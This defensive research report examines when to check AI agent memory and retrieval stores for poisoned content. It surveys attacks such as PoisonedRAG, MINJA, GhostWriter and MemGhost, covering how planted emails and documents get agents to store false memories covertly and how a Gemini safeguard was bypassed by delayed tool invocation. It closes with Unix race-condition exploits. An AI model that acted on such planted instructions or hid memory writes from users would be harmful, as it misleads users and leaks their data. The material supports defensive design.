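# When to check agent memory and retrieval stores for poisoned content: at the write, at the read, or again later

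## What do agents store, and at what points can it be checked?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works towards a goal over several steps, using tools to do things such as search files, send mail or run code. The model's built-in knowledge ends with its training, so to answer from a company's contracts or remember what a user asked for last week, the agent must fetch text from a store outside the model. A retrieval store is a searchable index of documents, and a memory store holds notes the agent has made for itself. A record is a single retrievable item in either kind of store, such as a passage from a manual or a remembered fact.

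Anyone who can get text into a store can influence what the agent does later. A poisoned record is one that an attacker planted for that purpose, and it can lie unused for weeks before the agent retrieves it and treats it as knowledge. The text therefore needs a check, which can run when the text arrives, when the agent retrieves it, or in between. The information available to the check differs at each point.

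### How a document index works

Models usually get outside documents through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes RAG as coupling a frozen language model with a body of texts that can change without retraining the model.

Before any query arrives, the system cuts each document into chunks, passages short enough to handle one by one. The simplest method takes a fixed number of tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, with some overlap, which is fast but can split an idea between chunks. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the system stores the vectors in an index. Passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. A good pipeline also keeps facts about the source, such as the headings, timestamps and authorship listed in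 *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

When a question comes in, the same embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the system takes the k chunks whose vectors lie nearest. Kim et al. (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, treat this step as the main decision in a RAG system. A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity. For a question vector a and a chunk vector b it is

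cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which equals 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. The system pastes the k winning chunks into the prompt beside the question, and the model writes its answer from both.

That formula accounts for neither a record's trustworthiness nor its age. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) notes that retrieval ranks records by similarity and never checks whether they can be trusted, so a convincing planted record can rank as high as a legitimate one. *PACMI* (2026), a proposal for managing outdated memories, points out that a stale memory can remain highly relevant to a question and so keep being retrieved.

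Tang and colleagues observe that every indexing method they review makes its decisions before the first question arrives, when nobody can tell whether they are right. They are discussing search quality, but a security check that runs during indexing has the same limitation.

### What changes when the agent writes

People choose what goes into a document index, either directly or through a scheduled job they set up. An agent's memory grows while the agent works, and the model itself often selects what to keep. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) divide this long-term memory into factual memory (preferences, policies, facts about the surroundings), experience memory (past actions and their outcomes) and procedural memory (steps the agent can load and follow). They consider procedural memory the more dangerous target because it directly governs what the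 agent does.

Agent memory can be as simple as a folder of Markdown text files, which is how the agent OpenClaw stores it, according to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent*, another agent framework, also saves reusable procedures, called skills, and loads them into later sessions.

More elaborate systems rewrite messages before storing them. Mem0, the memory system in Bhowmik's experiments, does this in two phases (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, *Mem0*, 2025). In the extraction phase, a model receives the newest pair of messages, ten earlier messages and a running summary of the conversation, and extracts candidate facts. In the update phase, the system fetches the ten existing memories most similar to each candidate, and the model picks one of four operations: add the fact, use it to extend an existing memory, delete a memory that it contradicts, or do nothing. The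 stored record is therefore a different text from the original message, and a new message can also alter an old record.

Agents also differ in how they read memory. Mem0 searches by similarity, much as RAG does. According to Dash and colleagues, Hermes copies its memory into the system prompt when a session opens. A check at that point can't compare the memories with the user's question, because the user hasn't asked one yet.

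### The three things an attack needs

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, give a compact notation for all this. Let M be the store and U the user's input, including any document or web page that comes with it. W is the mechanism that writes memories. After the agent has processed U, the store is

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M).

In a later session a new input U′ arrives. R retrieves records from the store, and the model G answers from the input and those records:

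y = G(U′, R(U′, M′)).

The union sign is a simplification, because a system like Mem0 also edits and deletes entries. The same notation works for a document index if W is the indexing job and U is the documents it reads.

An attacker who cannot change the store directly succeeds only if W writes the planted record, R retrieves it for some later input, and G acts on it as the attacker wants. Suppose, using invented rates, that 80% of attempts get the record into the store, a later question on the right topic retrieves a stored record 50% of the time, and the model follows a retrieved record 60% of the time. One attempt followed by one such question then succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. The rates can be multiplied because the second and third are conditional on success at the step before.

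For a single question, a defence that cuts any one of the three rates tenfold lowers their product to 0.024. But a stored record can be retrieved for many questions. Over ten related questions, if each is an independent trial, the attacker succeeds at least once with probability 0.8 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰), or about 0.78. A tenfold cut at the write lowers this to about 0.08. A tenfold cut at retrieval lowers it only to 0.8 × (1 − 0.97¹⁰), or about 0.21, because each question gives the record another chance to pass the check. This difference depends on the trials being independent. If the retrieval check always gives the same result for the same record, repeated questions don't give the record more chances to pass, and the probability is again about 0.08.

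The middle rate depends heavily on what people ask. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests of conversational behaviour, a separate model chose which memories to bring in. It retrieved planted memories in 90 to 95% of cases when the later conversation was on a related topic, and in 3 to 8% when it was not. Nobody knows when a record is written whether later conversations will be on a related topic.

### A company assistant

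From here on, this report uses an invented example. A company runs an assistant whose stores hold 100,000 records, counting both notes and document chunks. The stores gain 1,000 records a day. Employees send the assistant 2,000 queries a day, and it retrieves 10 records for each query, which makes 20,000 retrievals a day. On average, it retrieves each record once every five days, though it will retrieve some hourly and others perhaps never.

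The document index refreshes nightly at 02:00, and between refreshes the assistant works from last night's copy. An edit made at 09:00 reaches the assistant 17 hours later, and one made at 02:05 takes almost a full day. The assistant can also take actions, such as preparing payments to suppliers, so a false record of a supplier's bank account could cost money.

### Four ways into memory

Dash and colleagues identify four channels through which agents write to long-term memory. The channels differ in what triggers the write and what determines the wording of the record.

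| Channel | What starts the write | What settles the wording | In the company assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | A command to remember something | The command itself | An employee asks it to note a delivery date |
| Standing policy | Any incoming content that seems to fit a general rule in the system prompt, such as to save what is important | The model's judgement under that rule | It reads a supplier's email and keeps what looks useful |
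| Compaction | A system event, such as a full context window or the end of a session | A summarising prompt and the model's own summary | A long chat ends and it stores a digest |
| Experience turned into a procedure | A pattern in the agent's own work, such as a new workflow, a recovery from an error or a finished task | The model's judgement that the steps are worth reusing | It completes an invoice and saves the steps |

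The command in the first row can come from content the agent reads, such as a web page, as well as from the user. Language models receive instructions and data as one stream of tokens, so a sentence that looks like an instruction can trigger a write wherever it comes from. An outsider can also trigger compaction by supplying enough text to fill the context window, so that the summary is made while the planted content is still in view.

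For a checker, the important difference is between the first channel, explicit instruction, and the other three. The agent stores an explicit instruction as it arrives, so a filter on incoming messages can check the same text that will become the record. Dash and colleagues call this a direct write. They call the other three inferred writes, where the record does not exist until the model composes it. They also found that agents typically have no validation step between deciding to write a record and storing it, and that about half of the attempted poisonings in their benchmark ended up in memory.

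The four channels apply only to memory. Poisoning a document index is simpler, because anyone who can edit a document that the indexing job reads can change what the index holds after 02:00.

### Where a check can sit

Bhowmik distinguishes defences that act at the write, at the read and just before an action. It helps to split the write into the stages before and after extraction, and to add the long period when a record sits in the store. A check at any of these points produces a verdict, which the system may keep and reuse.

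A check that runs before extraction can examine the incoming material in its original form. In Bhowmik's set-up, that is the whole conversation turn and the speaker's name. For a document, it can be the whole file before chunking. This is the best point at which to judge a source. However, the record does not exist yet, and the check may lack some of the material that will go into it. Bhowmik's anomaly detector received one turn at a time, whereas Mem0's extractor also uses earlier messages and a summary. A harmless-looking turn can therefore contribute to a record that the check never examined.

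After extraction, the check can read the candidate record in the form the system is about to commit. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) specifies that a defence at this point can use the candidate, the channel it came through, and the contents of memory at that moment. It can detect, for instance, that a new bank account for a supplier contradicts the one on file. It cannot use records that arrive later, future questions or the model's future answers.

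Aegis, an open-source memory layer evaluated in *Utility Under Attack* (2026), checks writes before commit. It tests the length and structure of every write, then looks for sensitive data such as passwords and card numbers. An optional classifier runs only on certain writes, including those from untrusted or unknown origins and those going to memory shared by several agents. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) would go further and quarantine each new record until a validation step confirms that its source still has the authority to write and that its provenance (its recorded origin) is trustworthy. Such a step is uncommon. Of the 435 works they surveyed, 269 dealt with retrieval and 87 with validation, mostly by implication. Checks before extraction and checks before commit both count as write-time checks.

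Pulipaka and colleagues note that in memory managers of the Mem0 type, a separate process may consolidate memories after the exchange is over. When this happens, a filter inside the chat never handles the final record, so a check before commit has to run in that separate process.

A re-scan examines records at rest. It can compare a record with the whole store, including everything that arrived later, and can use a detector built after the record arrived. In the company assistant, a full re-scan covers 100,000 records, as many as arrive in a hundred days. A re-scan runs without a question, so the record's use has to be guessed, and its origin is available only if someone recorded it at the time. Published designs come close to re-scanning but don't quite do it. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes a system that gives each memory a trust score between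 0 and 1 and, over time, lowers the weight of suspicious or stale entries or drops them, but its checks still run when the agent appends or retrieves.

A retrieval-time check runs after the search and before the model reads the results. It can use the question, the ten records that the search returned, and the fact that these ten came up together, but only if the designer passes this information to it. The screen in *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) compares each retrieved memory with the current query and drops those that are not directly relevant, as well as unverifiable claims from untrusted outside sources. Bhowmik's own retrieval-time check sent each memory to a model separately, without the question or the turn it came from. That design loses the extra context, which is the main advantage of checking late, and still has the main drawback, the loss of the source. OpenClaw avoids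 that drawback by keeping provenance records for its memory files, and it leaves files marked as untrusted out of the context that it loads automatically.

An action-time check comes last, after the model has proposed a tool call. It can compare the specific operation and its arguments, such as a payment of a certain sum to a certain account, with current information, such as the latest supplier register. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that this decision is separate from any made at retrieval. A former policy may be eligible for answering a question about last year but not for guiding action today. Records that pass individually may conflict when the system combines them. Even a sound, consistent set of records does not establish that the assistant is allowed to make the payment.

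An action-time check often can't trace a proposed action back to the records behind it. Unless the system has logged which records were used, the check can't tell whether an account number came from the register or from a planted note. It also covers only actions, so if the assistant tells an employee the false account number and the employee makes the transfer, the check never runs because there is no tool call. Retrieval-time and action-time checks are both called use-time checks.

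### How an old verdict goes wrong

Any check can reach the wrong verdict when it runs, but a verdict that was sound, or at least reasonable, at the time can also stop being valid later.

Content may change after it passes a check. Suppose a document with payment instructions passes a check on Monday at 15:00. Somebody edits the document at 18:00, and the nightly refresh takes in the new version at 02:00. If the system files its verdicts by document name, the new text inherits the old approval. The same thing happens in a memory store when the update phase merges a new message into an existing record and the record keeps its identity. In computer security, this kind of flaw is called time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU), and *Mind the Gap* (2025) deals with it in agents built on language models.

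The situation around a record can also change while its text stays the same. Gao and colleagues study two attacks that rely on this. In compositional poisoning, the attacker spreads the harm over several records that each look plausible alone and mislead the agent only when it retrieves them together. For example, one note might mention that a supplier has a second account, another that payments to that account clear faster, and a third might give the account number. A check made when the first note arrived, before the other two existed, could reasonably have judged it harmless. The second attack uses a dormant record, which has no effect until a particular occasion, such as the month-end report. The problem can also arise without an attacker. *STALE* (2026) tests agents on memories that were true when the agent stored them but no longer are. In all these cases, comparing the stored text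 with the text that the check approved would reveal nothing.

The grounds for a verdict can also change while the record and its use stay the same. If the company installs a better detector in March, the records that came in earlier still have the old detector's verdict. A source may also become less trusted. Ding and colleagues warn that a record written with permission can still license an action after the authority behind that permission has been revoked. Or suppose the company learns that an intruder has been reading and sending mail from a supplier's account since the spring. Every record from that account now needs another check, including the accurate ones. If the store did not keep track of where records came from, the company cannot pick these out and has to check all 100,000.

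## Which poisoning attacks have been reported, in laboratories and in products?

The reported attacks differ mostly in how much access the attacker needs. The earliest required the ability to write text directly into the store. Later ones required only an ordinary user account, and the newest require only the victim's email address. Access affects when to check, because a write-time check can stop only the writes that pass through it.

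### Direct access to the store

In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), the attacker picks a question and a false answer, then adds a few texts to the document index. Each text has to rank high for that question and lead the model to the false answer. With five texts per question in a database of millions of texts, the attack succeeded 90% of the time. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reduced the number of added texts to one per question.

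*AgentPoison* (2024) applied the idea to agents, including a driving agent and one that searches hospital records. The attack is a backdoor in which the planted records are meant to come up only when a query contains a trigger the attacker chose. With under 0.1% of the records poisoned, the attack worked more than 80% of the time on average, and performance on ordinary queries fell by less than 1%. In the company assistant, 0.1% would be 100 of the 100,000 records, and nobody would find them by watching for a general drop in answer quality.

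The PoisonedRAG result depended on an unusually simple search. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, repeated the attack on three sets of questions with six language models. When the system searched whole documents, the attack succeeded 84 to 93% of the time. They then cut the documents into chunks and added a reranker, a second model that reorders the search results by how well each passage answers the question. The success rate fell to 12 to 17%, because chunking had broken up the planted text and the fragments no longer looked like good answers.

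Nie and colleagues then built an attack that accounts for chunking and reranking, and it succeeded 89 to 96% of the time against the full pipeline. In its main version, the attacker tunes the text against a reranker of the same type as the victim's. In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that the older attacks' success rates dropped by a further 40 to 50% when users reworded the question. Their own attack lost only 7%, although the attacker knew nothing about the target system.

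Changing the search method has also had mixed results. In *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), adding keyword search to vector search cut the rate at which planted documents came up together from 38% to zero. But the texts that Hu and colleagues planted came up almost every time, even in an engine that combines the two methods. A company that tested its index with the original PoisonedRAG attack would learn very little about its exposure to the newer attacks.

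*When Agents Remember Too Much* calls it impractical to assume that an attacker can reach the memory store or talk to the agent directly. Assuming access is often fair for a document index, since many people may be able to edit the source documents. Memory stores can also be more open than their owners think. In April 2026, Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that the starter toolkit for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform for building and running agents, automatically created access roles that were far too broad. According to SecureW2's summary, *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*, any agent could read and poison the memory of every other agent in the account. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, responded that nobody should use those roles in production.

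An attacker who took over one such agent could write directly into another's memory. The write would bypass any filter the second agent runs on its own input, so only a re-scan or a check when the record is used could catch it.

### An ordinary user account

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that needs no direct access to the agent's memory. The attacker only types queries and reads the answers, as a regular user would. The tested agents store past queries, with the reasoning that answered them, in a memory shared by all users. When a new query arrives, the agents use similar past queries and their reasoning as examples.

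Suppose an attacker wants an agent to answer questions about patient A with patient B's data. The attacker asks a normal question about A and adds a false explanation for why the agent should look under B. The agent repeats that explanation in its reasoning, and the system stores the exchange. The attacker then asks similar questions with less and less of the explanation attached. The agent keeps looking under B because it now has its own earlier answers as examples. The last stored records pair an innocent-looking question with corrupted reasoning. When a doctor asks about A, the search returns these records because the questions are similar.

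On average across the experiments, 98.2% of the attack queries produced a malicious record, and 76.8% of the later victim queries triggered the corrupted reasoning. The second figure ranged from 57% on one hospital dataset to 99% for a shopping agent.

These memories were nearly empty at the start, which favours the attacker. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate on that hospital dataset fell from 69% to 31%. It stayed above 80% on a second hospital dataset and in the shopping task. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* reports a steeper fall, from 62% to about 7%, once the store held legitimate memories about the victim, though it tested only one pair of patients. A well-filled memory can help, but it would be unwise to rely on it.

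The attack as described also depends on users sharing a memory store. Giving each user a separate store would stop it, unless the attacker hijacked the victim's account.

A filter on incoming queries worked only when its designers knew what to look for. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o screen queries with a prompt describing this attack. It flagged 131 of 135 attack queries on the first hospital dataset but none of 135 in the shopping task. A general prompt about possible risks caught 53 of the 135 shopping attack queries, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries on the hospital dataset.

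### Only a message to the agent

An agent that reads email takes in text from anyone who knows the address. *When Agents Remember Too Much*, which also proposes the retrieval screen described earlier, presents an attack that exploits this, called GhostWriter. In one example, an email claims that a colleague's address has changed. The agent stores the new address, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, the message goes to the attacker. Across five agent designs and four models, the agents stored the planted content about 98% of the time, and it took effect about 60% of the time. Gao and colleagues found that records arriving through tools or other agents corrupted answers more often than records from user input.

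Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran the most demanding test, in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*. Their attack, MemGhost, sends one email to an agent that handles an inbox, and the attacker gets no feedback and no second try. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent stored the false memory, its visible reply did not reveal this, and the memory then changed the agent's behaviour in a separate session. To write the emails, they trained a language model offline against an imitation agent, rewarding the model when the imitation agent stored the memory without mentioning it.

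On 56 test cases in which the agent ran scheduled inbox checks in the background, MemGhost succeeded 87.5% of the time against OpenClaw running GPT-5.4 and 71.4% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Code SDK, a toolkit for building agents, running Sonnet 4.6. When a user asked for the inbox check, the rates were 75% and 48%, respectively. Replacing OpenClaw's memory files with Mem0 lowered the background success rate only slightly, to 85.7%.

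The researchers wrote 200 false memories, placed each one directly in OpenClaw's memory, and kept the 108 that changed its behaviour, so the test cases were not a random sample. If the other 92 had also failed in the full attack, OpenClaw's background rate over all 200 would be about 0.875 × 108/200, or 47%. A careful attacker could make the same selection, so 87.5% is the better guide to a targeted attack and 47% to a careless one.

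Existing detectors missed many of the malicious emails. DataSentinel, which inspects incoming text, missed 92%. AgentDoG, which reviews everything the agent did, missed 93% on OpenClaw and 40% on the Claude Code SDK.

Zhang and colleagues found that a much simpler measure exposed the attack better: the user also asked the agent to say what it had checked and what actions it had taken. The attack's complete success rate then fell from 75% to 1.8% on OpenClaw, and from 48% to 23% on the Claude Code SDK. But the agents still stored the false memory in 68% and 34% of cases, respectively. To remove it, the user would have to read the reply, understand it and delete the entry, and in background mode there may be no reply.

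In MemGhost, the researchers wrote the later question to bring out the planted memory. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, instead planted one poisoned tool result and let the agent carry on with routine office, travel, banking and chat tasks. They compared five memory systems, using GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent's model. Four of the five stored at least part of the poison nearly every time, yet the poison affected only 8 to 21% of later tasks. Wording tuned to each memory system raised that range to 9 to 46%.

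When the memories already held about 50 harmless conversations, the poison affected at most about 5% of later tasks, and none in Letta, one of the five systems. Even at a low rate per task, the chance that at least one task is affected grows with the number of tasks. In Memora, another of the five, this happened in 45% of the runs.

### Demonstrations on products

The security researcher Johann Rehberger carried out several of the best-known demonstrations. According to Techzine, in September 2024 he made ChatGPT store in its memory that its user was 102 years old, and Google and other chatbot developers then restricted long-term memory.

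Rehberger next targeted Google's Gemini. In Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, he explains that Gemini generally does not call certain sensitive tools while it is processing untrusted data. He got around this with a document containing a hidden instruction to write to memory later, in response to something the user did. Gemini was then processing the user's message, so the call no longer seemed to come from the document. OECD's *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025) reports that the method planted false data in long-term memory.

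This is close to a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, because the safeguard was active while Gemini read the document but the write came afterwards. Google had earlier responded to delayed tool calls by restricting the links Gemini could display, which closed the known way of leaking data, but according to Techzine it took no further steps against the underlying problem. Later in 2025, other researchers demonstrated 14 attack scenarios on Gemini assistants using emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. Schneier on Security's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (2025) lists permanent memory poisoning among them.

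Unit 42 also attacked Amazon Bedrock Agents, a different service from AgentCore. In *Breaking AI Agents*, Chen and Lu (2025) identified an agent's tools, exploited them, and then poisoned its memory so that it kept leaking data. Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* covers the memory attack, which uses indirect prompt injection (instructions hidden in content that the agent reads).

In AWS guidance, the lowest maturity level is memory that is written without validation and read without any check for tampering. The next level adds checks on the type, length and format of a write, but a well-formed false statement would pass all of them.

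Microsoft has described a similar problem in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office assistant, based on cases that Rehberger, Håkon Måløy and Gal Zror reported. In its simplified scenario, a shared document contains hidden instructions that have no effect when the assistant reads them. Days later, an unrelated conversation triggers them, the assistant changes its memory, and the attacker starts receiving the user's schedule. Microsoft says that classifiers now strip malicious input before Copilot saves a memory, and that Copilot is designed to check every explicit memory write against what the user intended. It also advises designers to check memories again at retrieval for relevance, freshness and tampering. In separate guidance, Microsoft tells developers to test for attacks that build up over several sessions and to log every memory operation with its provenance.

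### Attempts outside the laboratory

The best evidence of real use comes from advertising. In February 2026, Microsoft reported on "Summarize with AI" buttons that open an assistant with a prefilled prompt. Besides asking for a summary, the prompt tells the assistant to remember the company behind the button as a trusted source. In a 60-day review of links in email traffic, Microsoft's researchers found over 50 such prompts from 31 real companies in 14 industries. The companies could use ready-made tools, whose makers market the technique as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

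The researchers counted attempts. They did not measure how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the instruction or whether any recommendation changed. They did show, using a made-up website, that a click could save the site in an assistant's memory as a trusted source. Microsoft also says that results varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier.

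These prompts arrive in the user's input box, so a write-time check that trusts text from that box will accept them even though the user didn't write them.

### How long the poison waits

The checks in the last column below follow from how each attack works. They are not the results of trials.

| Attack | Wait between planting and effect | Check that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| *PoisonedRAG* | Until someone asks the chosen question | At retrieval, by comparing the passages with other sources |
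| *AgentPoison* | Until a query contains the trigger | At retrieval, by dropping records of unknown origin |
| MINJA | Possibly moments, as the attacker can act just before the victim | Before the action, when the question names one patient and the database call another |
| GhostWriter | Until the user next writes to the colleague | Before the action, by looking up the address in a directory |
| MemGhost | Until a later session | At the write, by keeping email content out of memory files that load every time |
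| ChatGPT demonstration | Until a later conversation | At the write, by asking the user to confirm |
| Gemini demonstration | Until a later user message for the write, then any later session | At the write, by tracing the call back to the document |
| Bedrock Agents demonstration | Until a later session | At the write, by checking whether outside content shaped the memory |
| Copilot scenario | Days, in Microsoft's hypothetical case | At the write, by comparing it with what the user asked for |
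| "Summarize with AI" links | Weeks, in Microsoft's hypothetical case | At the write, by recording that a link supplied the text |

Inspecting the text alone can't reveal that GhostWriter's address is false, because a sentence saying that a colleague has a new address looks the same whether or not it is true. The check has to use information from outside the record.

Poisoned content can keep affecting an agent for many sessions. Yang and colleagues followed agents for up to 60 sessions, and in four of the five memory systems the poison affected fewer tasks over time. In Letta, which keeps a core memory permanently in context, it still affected about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later. Letta did not have the earlier conversations that protected it in the other test.

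### What the record cannot show

These reports are not enough to estimate how common successful poisoning is. That would require knowing how many agents are deployed and how many of them acted differently because of poisoned records. Microsoft's review gives neither number, and a demonstration on a product shows only that a skilled researcher succeeded at least once, on the version tested.

The laboratory percentages don't fill the gap, and they are hard to compare with each other. Yang and colleagues count a memory as poisoned even if it keeps only a fragment of the planted text, whereas Zhang and colleagues require the full meaning in a form the agent can reuse. Lin and colleagues point out that the main tests by Pulipaka and colleagues measure storage and later use separately, so the reported rate of later use is not the success rate of a whole attack.

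The shortage of confirmed victims is weak evidence of safety, because a planted preference for one supplier looks much like a real one, and the person who receives the biased advice may have no reason to check the agent's memory. Logs that link each memory to its source and to the answers it influenced would help investigators count attacks. Microsoft describes that kind of tracing as its goal for Copilot, which already records when a memory changes.

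## What do race conditions in operating systems and databases teach?

Programmers dealt with outdated checks long before AI agents existed. Operating systems and databases run many tasks at once, so one program can change a file or a row just after another has checked it. A race condition occurs when the result depends on which program gets there first. Time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaws are one kind. Programmers have tried many remedies, some of which failed, and agent developers are now borrowing them.

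### A file name that changes its meaning

On Unix systems, some programs have more permissions than the users who start them. For example, a mail-delivery program has to write to every user's mailbox, so it runs as root, the account that can read and change everything. When a user asks such a program to write to a file, the program should first check that the user has permission to write to that file.

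Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, describe the usual way of doing this and how it fails. The program makes two system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The call `access` asks whether the user may write to the file with a certain name. If the answer is yes, the program calls `open` with the same name and starts writing. An attacker can exploit this as follows:

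1. The attacker creates a harmless file called /tmp/X and asks the program to write to it.
2. The program calls `access` on /tmp/X, and the kernel answers yes because the attacker owns the file.
3. The attacker deletes /tmp/X and creates a link with the same name that leads to the system's password file.
4. The program calls `open` on /tmp/X. Since the program runs as root, the kernel opens the password file for writing.

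Both calls worked as designed, but the name referred to a different file the second time. Several versions of xterm, a terminal program, had this flaw. The mail program binmail had a similar one, because it checked that a mailbox was an ordinary file rather than a link before adding the letter to it. An attacker who swapped in a link to the password file between the two steps could add a line to that file and log in as root without a password.

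Bishop and Dilger conclude that an attack needs two conditions. The program must have an interval between two steps where the second relies on the first, and the attacker must be able to change what the program relies on during that interval. If the program relies on a file in a directory that the attacker can't alter, the interval is harmless. Their tool reported 24 such intervals in the source code of the mail program sendmail. They checked these by hand and found five that an attacker could use in the right environment.

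The same two conditions apply to the company assistant. The hours between a document's check and the nightly refresh are dangerous if a supplier can edit it in the evening, but harmless if it sits in an archive that nobody can edit.

### Check the object, not its name

In Unix, a file descriptor is a safer way to refer to a file than its name. The kernel gives a program this number when it opens a file, and the number keeps referring to that same file even if somebody reassigns the name. Bishop and Dilger found that another program can't switch files between the check and the use if both steps use the descriptor. One of the sendmail flaws came from reading a file's permissions and later setting them, both by name. The next version fixed it by setting permissions through the descriptor.

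A descriptor fixes which file the program uses, but Bishop and Dilger point out that when a program reads a file, an attacker can succeed just by altering the contents. A memory record can likewise keep its identifier while its text changes, so an approval has to refer to the text itself, for example through a version number that increases with every edit.

### Check the copy that will be used

A program can also check the right object and then use a different copy of it. Watson's *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* examines security tools, called wrappers, that inspect a program's system calls before the kernel carries them out. A call that involves a file path or a network address often contains only a pointer to that text in the program's memory. The wrapper copies the text and checks it, and the kernel then makes its own copy from the same place. Another part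 of the attacker's program can overwrite the text after the wrapper copies it but before the kernel does.

Watson used this race against Sysjail, a tool that confines programs to certain network addresses, so that Sysjail approved one address and the kernel used another. In a toolkit with 23 wrappers for Unix systems, 16 had at least one flaw of this general kind. The time between the two copies was often 5,000 to 15,000 processor cycles, less than five microseconds on Watson's machine, yet the attacks succeeded every time. On a single-processor computer, the attacker could lengthen this time by arranging for part of the text to be on disk, so the kernel had to wait for it.

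The same trick worked on the wrappers that only kept logs. The log recorded a harmless command while the kernel ran a different one, which would mislead anyone who later investigated. In Light Blue Touchpaper's *USENIX WOOT07, Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007), Watson blames a long-standing, mistaken assumption that a system call is atomic, meaning it happens as one indivisible step.

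The obvious remedy is for the wrapper and the kernel to share one copy. *Evading System Sandbox Containment*, a response by the creator of Systrace, which Watson had defeated, says that the first Systrace prototype did this with a buffer inside the kernel, which slowed it slightly. Watson warns that a shared copy stops an attacker from replacing the text but not from changing what the text refers to. The wrapper and the kernel may both read "/tmp/X" and still reach different files. Watson calls this a semantic race, and preventing it requires a check inside the kernel while the kernel has the object locked.

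An agent can easily have the two-copy flaw. Suppose the company assistant sends a record's identifier to a separate guard service. The guard fetches the record and approves it, and the assistant then fetches the record again for the model. If the record changes between the two fetches, the model receives unchecked text. To avoid this, the guard should return the text it approved, and the assistant should use only that text.

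### Make check and use a single step

*Fixing Races for Fun and Profit* (Dean and Hu, 2004) proves that no ordering of calls can make `access` and `open` safe. The proof assumes that the system has no single operation that both checks a file and acquires it, and that the attacker can win every race. The attacker then puts the permitted file in place just before each permission check and swaps in the protected file just after it. Every check finds the permitted file and every other call finds the protected one, so the program never detects an inconsistency. Dean and Hu add that the argument covers other TOCTOU problems of the same form.

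The secure solution is to drop the separate check and let the operation enforce the rule. Borisov, Johnson and colleagues (2005) tested one way to do this in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, a reply to an earlier paper with the same main title. The program starts a helper process that permanently gives up root privileges and tries to open the file with the user's own rights. The kernel refuses if the user isn't allowed to open the file; otherwise, the helper passes the file descriptor back to the program. On their Linux machine, this took 135 microseconds, compared with 3 for the unsafe method of checking and opening the file in separate calls.

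The company could do something similar with payments. The assistant might look up a supplier's account in the register and send the money some time later. It would be safer for the payment system to compare the account with the register in the same database transaction that releases the money, so that no one could change the register in between. This works only where an authoritative register exists, and many things an agent remembers, such as a customer's preferences, don't have one.

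### Repeating the check

Dean and Hu also proposed a method for systems that can't be changed. The program calls `access` and `open`, then repeats the pair k more times, checking after each repeat that `open` reached the same file as before. The attacker needs the permitted file in place for every `access` and the protected file for every `open`. There are 2k + 2 calls, so the attacker has to switch the files in each of the 2k + 1 gaps between them.

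If the attacker wins each race independently with probability p, the chance of winning them all is about

p^(2k+1).

With p = 0.1 and k = 7, the attacker must win 15 races, and the chance of winning them all is 10⁻¹⁵. The program's work grows linearly with k, while the attacker's chance shrinks exponentially, much as it does when a cryptographic key gets longer.

Dean and Hu's measurements seemed to support this. Against the plain pair of calls, their attack worked once in 1.5 million attempts on a Linux machine with one processor, and in about 12% of attempts on a Solaris machine with two. When they made the races artificially easy to win, the attack almost always succeeded without extra rounds. One extra round cut the success rate to 43%, and five cut it to about 0.5%.

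A year later, Borisov and colleagues broke the method by taking control of the timing. They gave the program a file name that led through a maze of nested directories, at least some of which the kernel had to fetch from disk. On Linux, resolving one such name could make the kernel go through more than 80,000 directories and 300 megabytes of data. The program had to sleep meanwhile, which gave the attacker plenty of time.

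The attacker also had to know when each call began. Unix records the last time anyone followed a link, so the attacker placed a link near the start of the path and watched its timestamp. When the timestamp changed, the call had passed that link and was on its way into the maze. The attacker could then redirect the name for the next call without disturbing the current one, and repeat this for each later call.

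With k = 7, which was supposed to give the attacker odds of 10⁻¹⁵, the attack succeeded in 92 of 100 trials on FreeBSD, 98 on Linux and 100 on Solaris. If the 15 races were independent and equally hard, even 92 successes mean that the attacker won each race more than 99% of the time. With k = 100, the attack still succeeded in 22 trials on Linux, 83 on Solaris and 100 on FreeBSD. With larger mazes, it succeeded in 83 of 100 trials on Linux even at k = 1,000. Putting the calls in random order didn't stop the attack either, because the attacker could find out which call was running.

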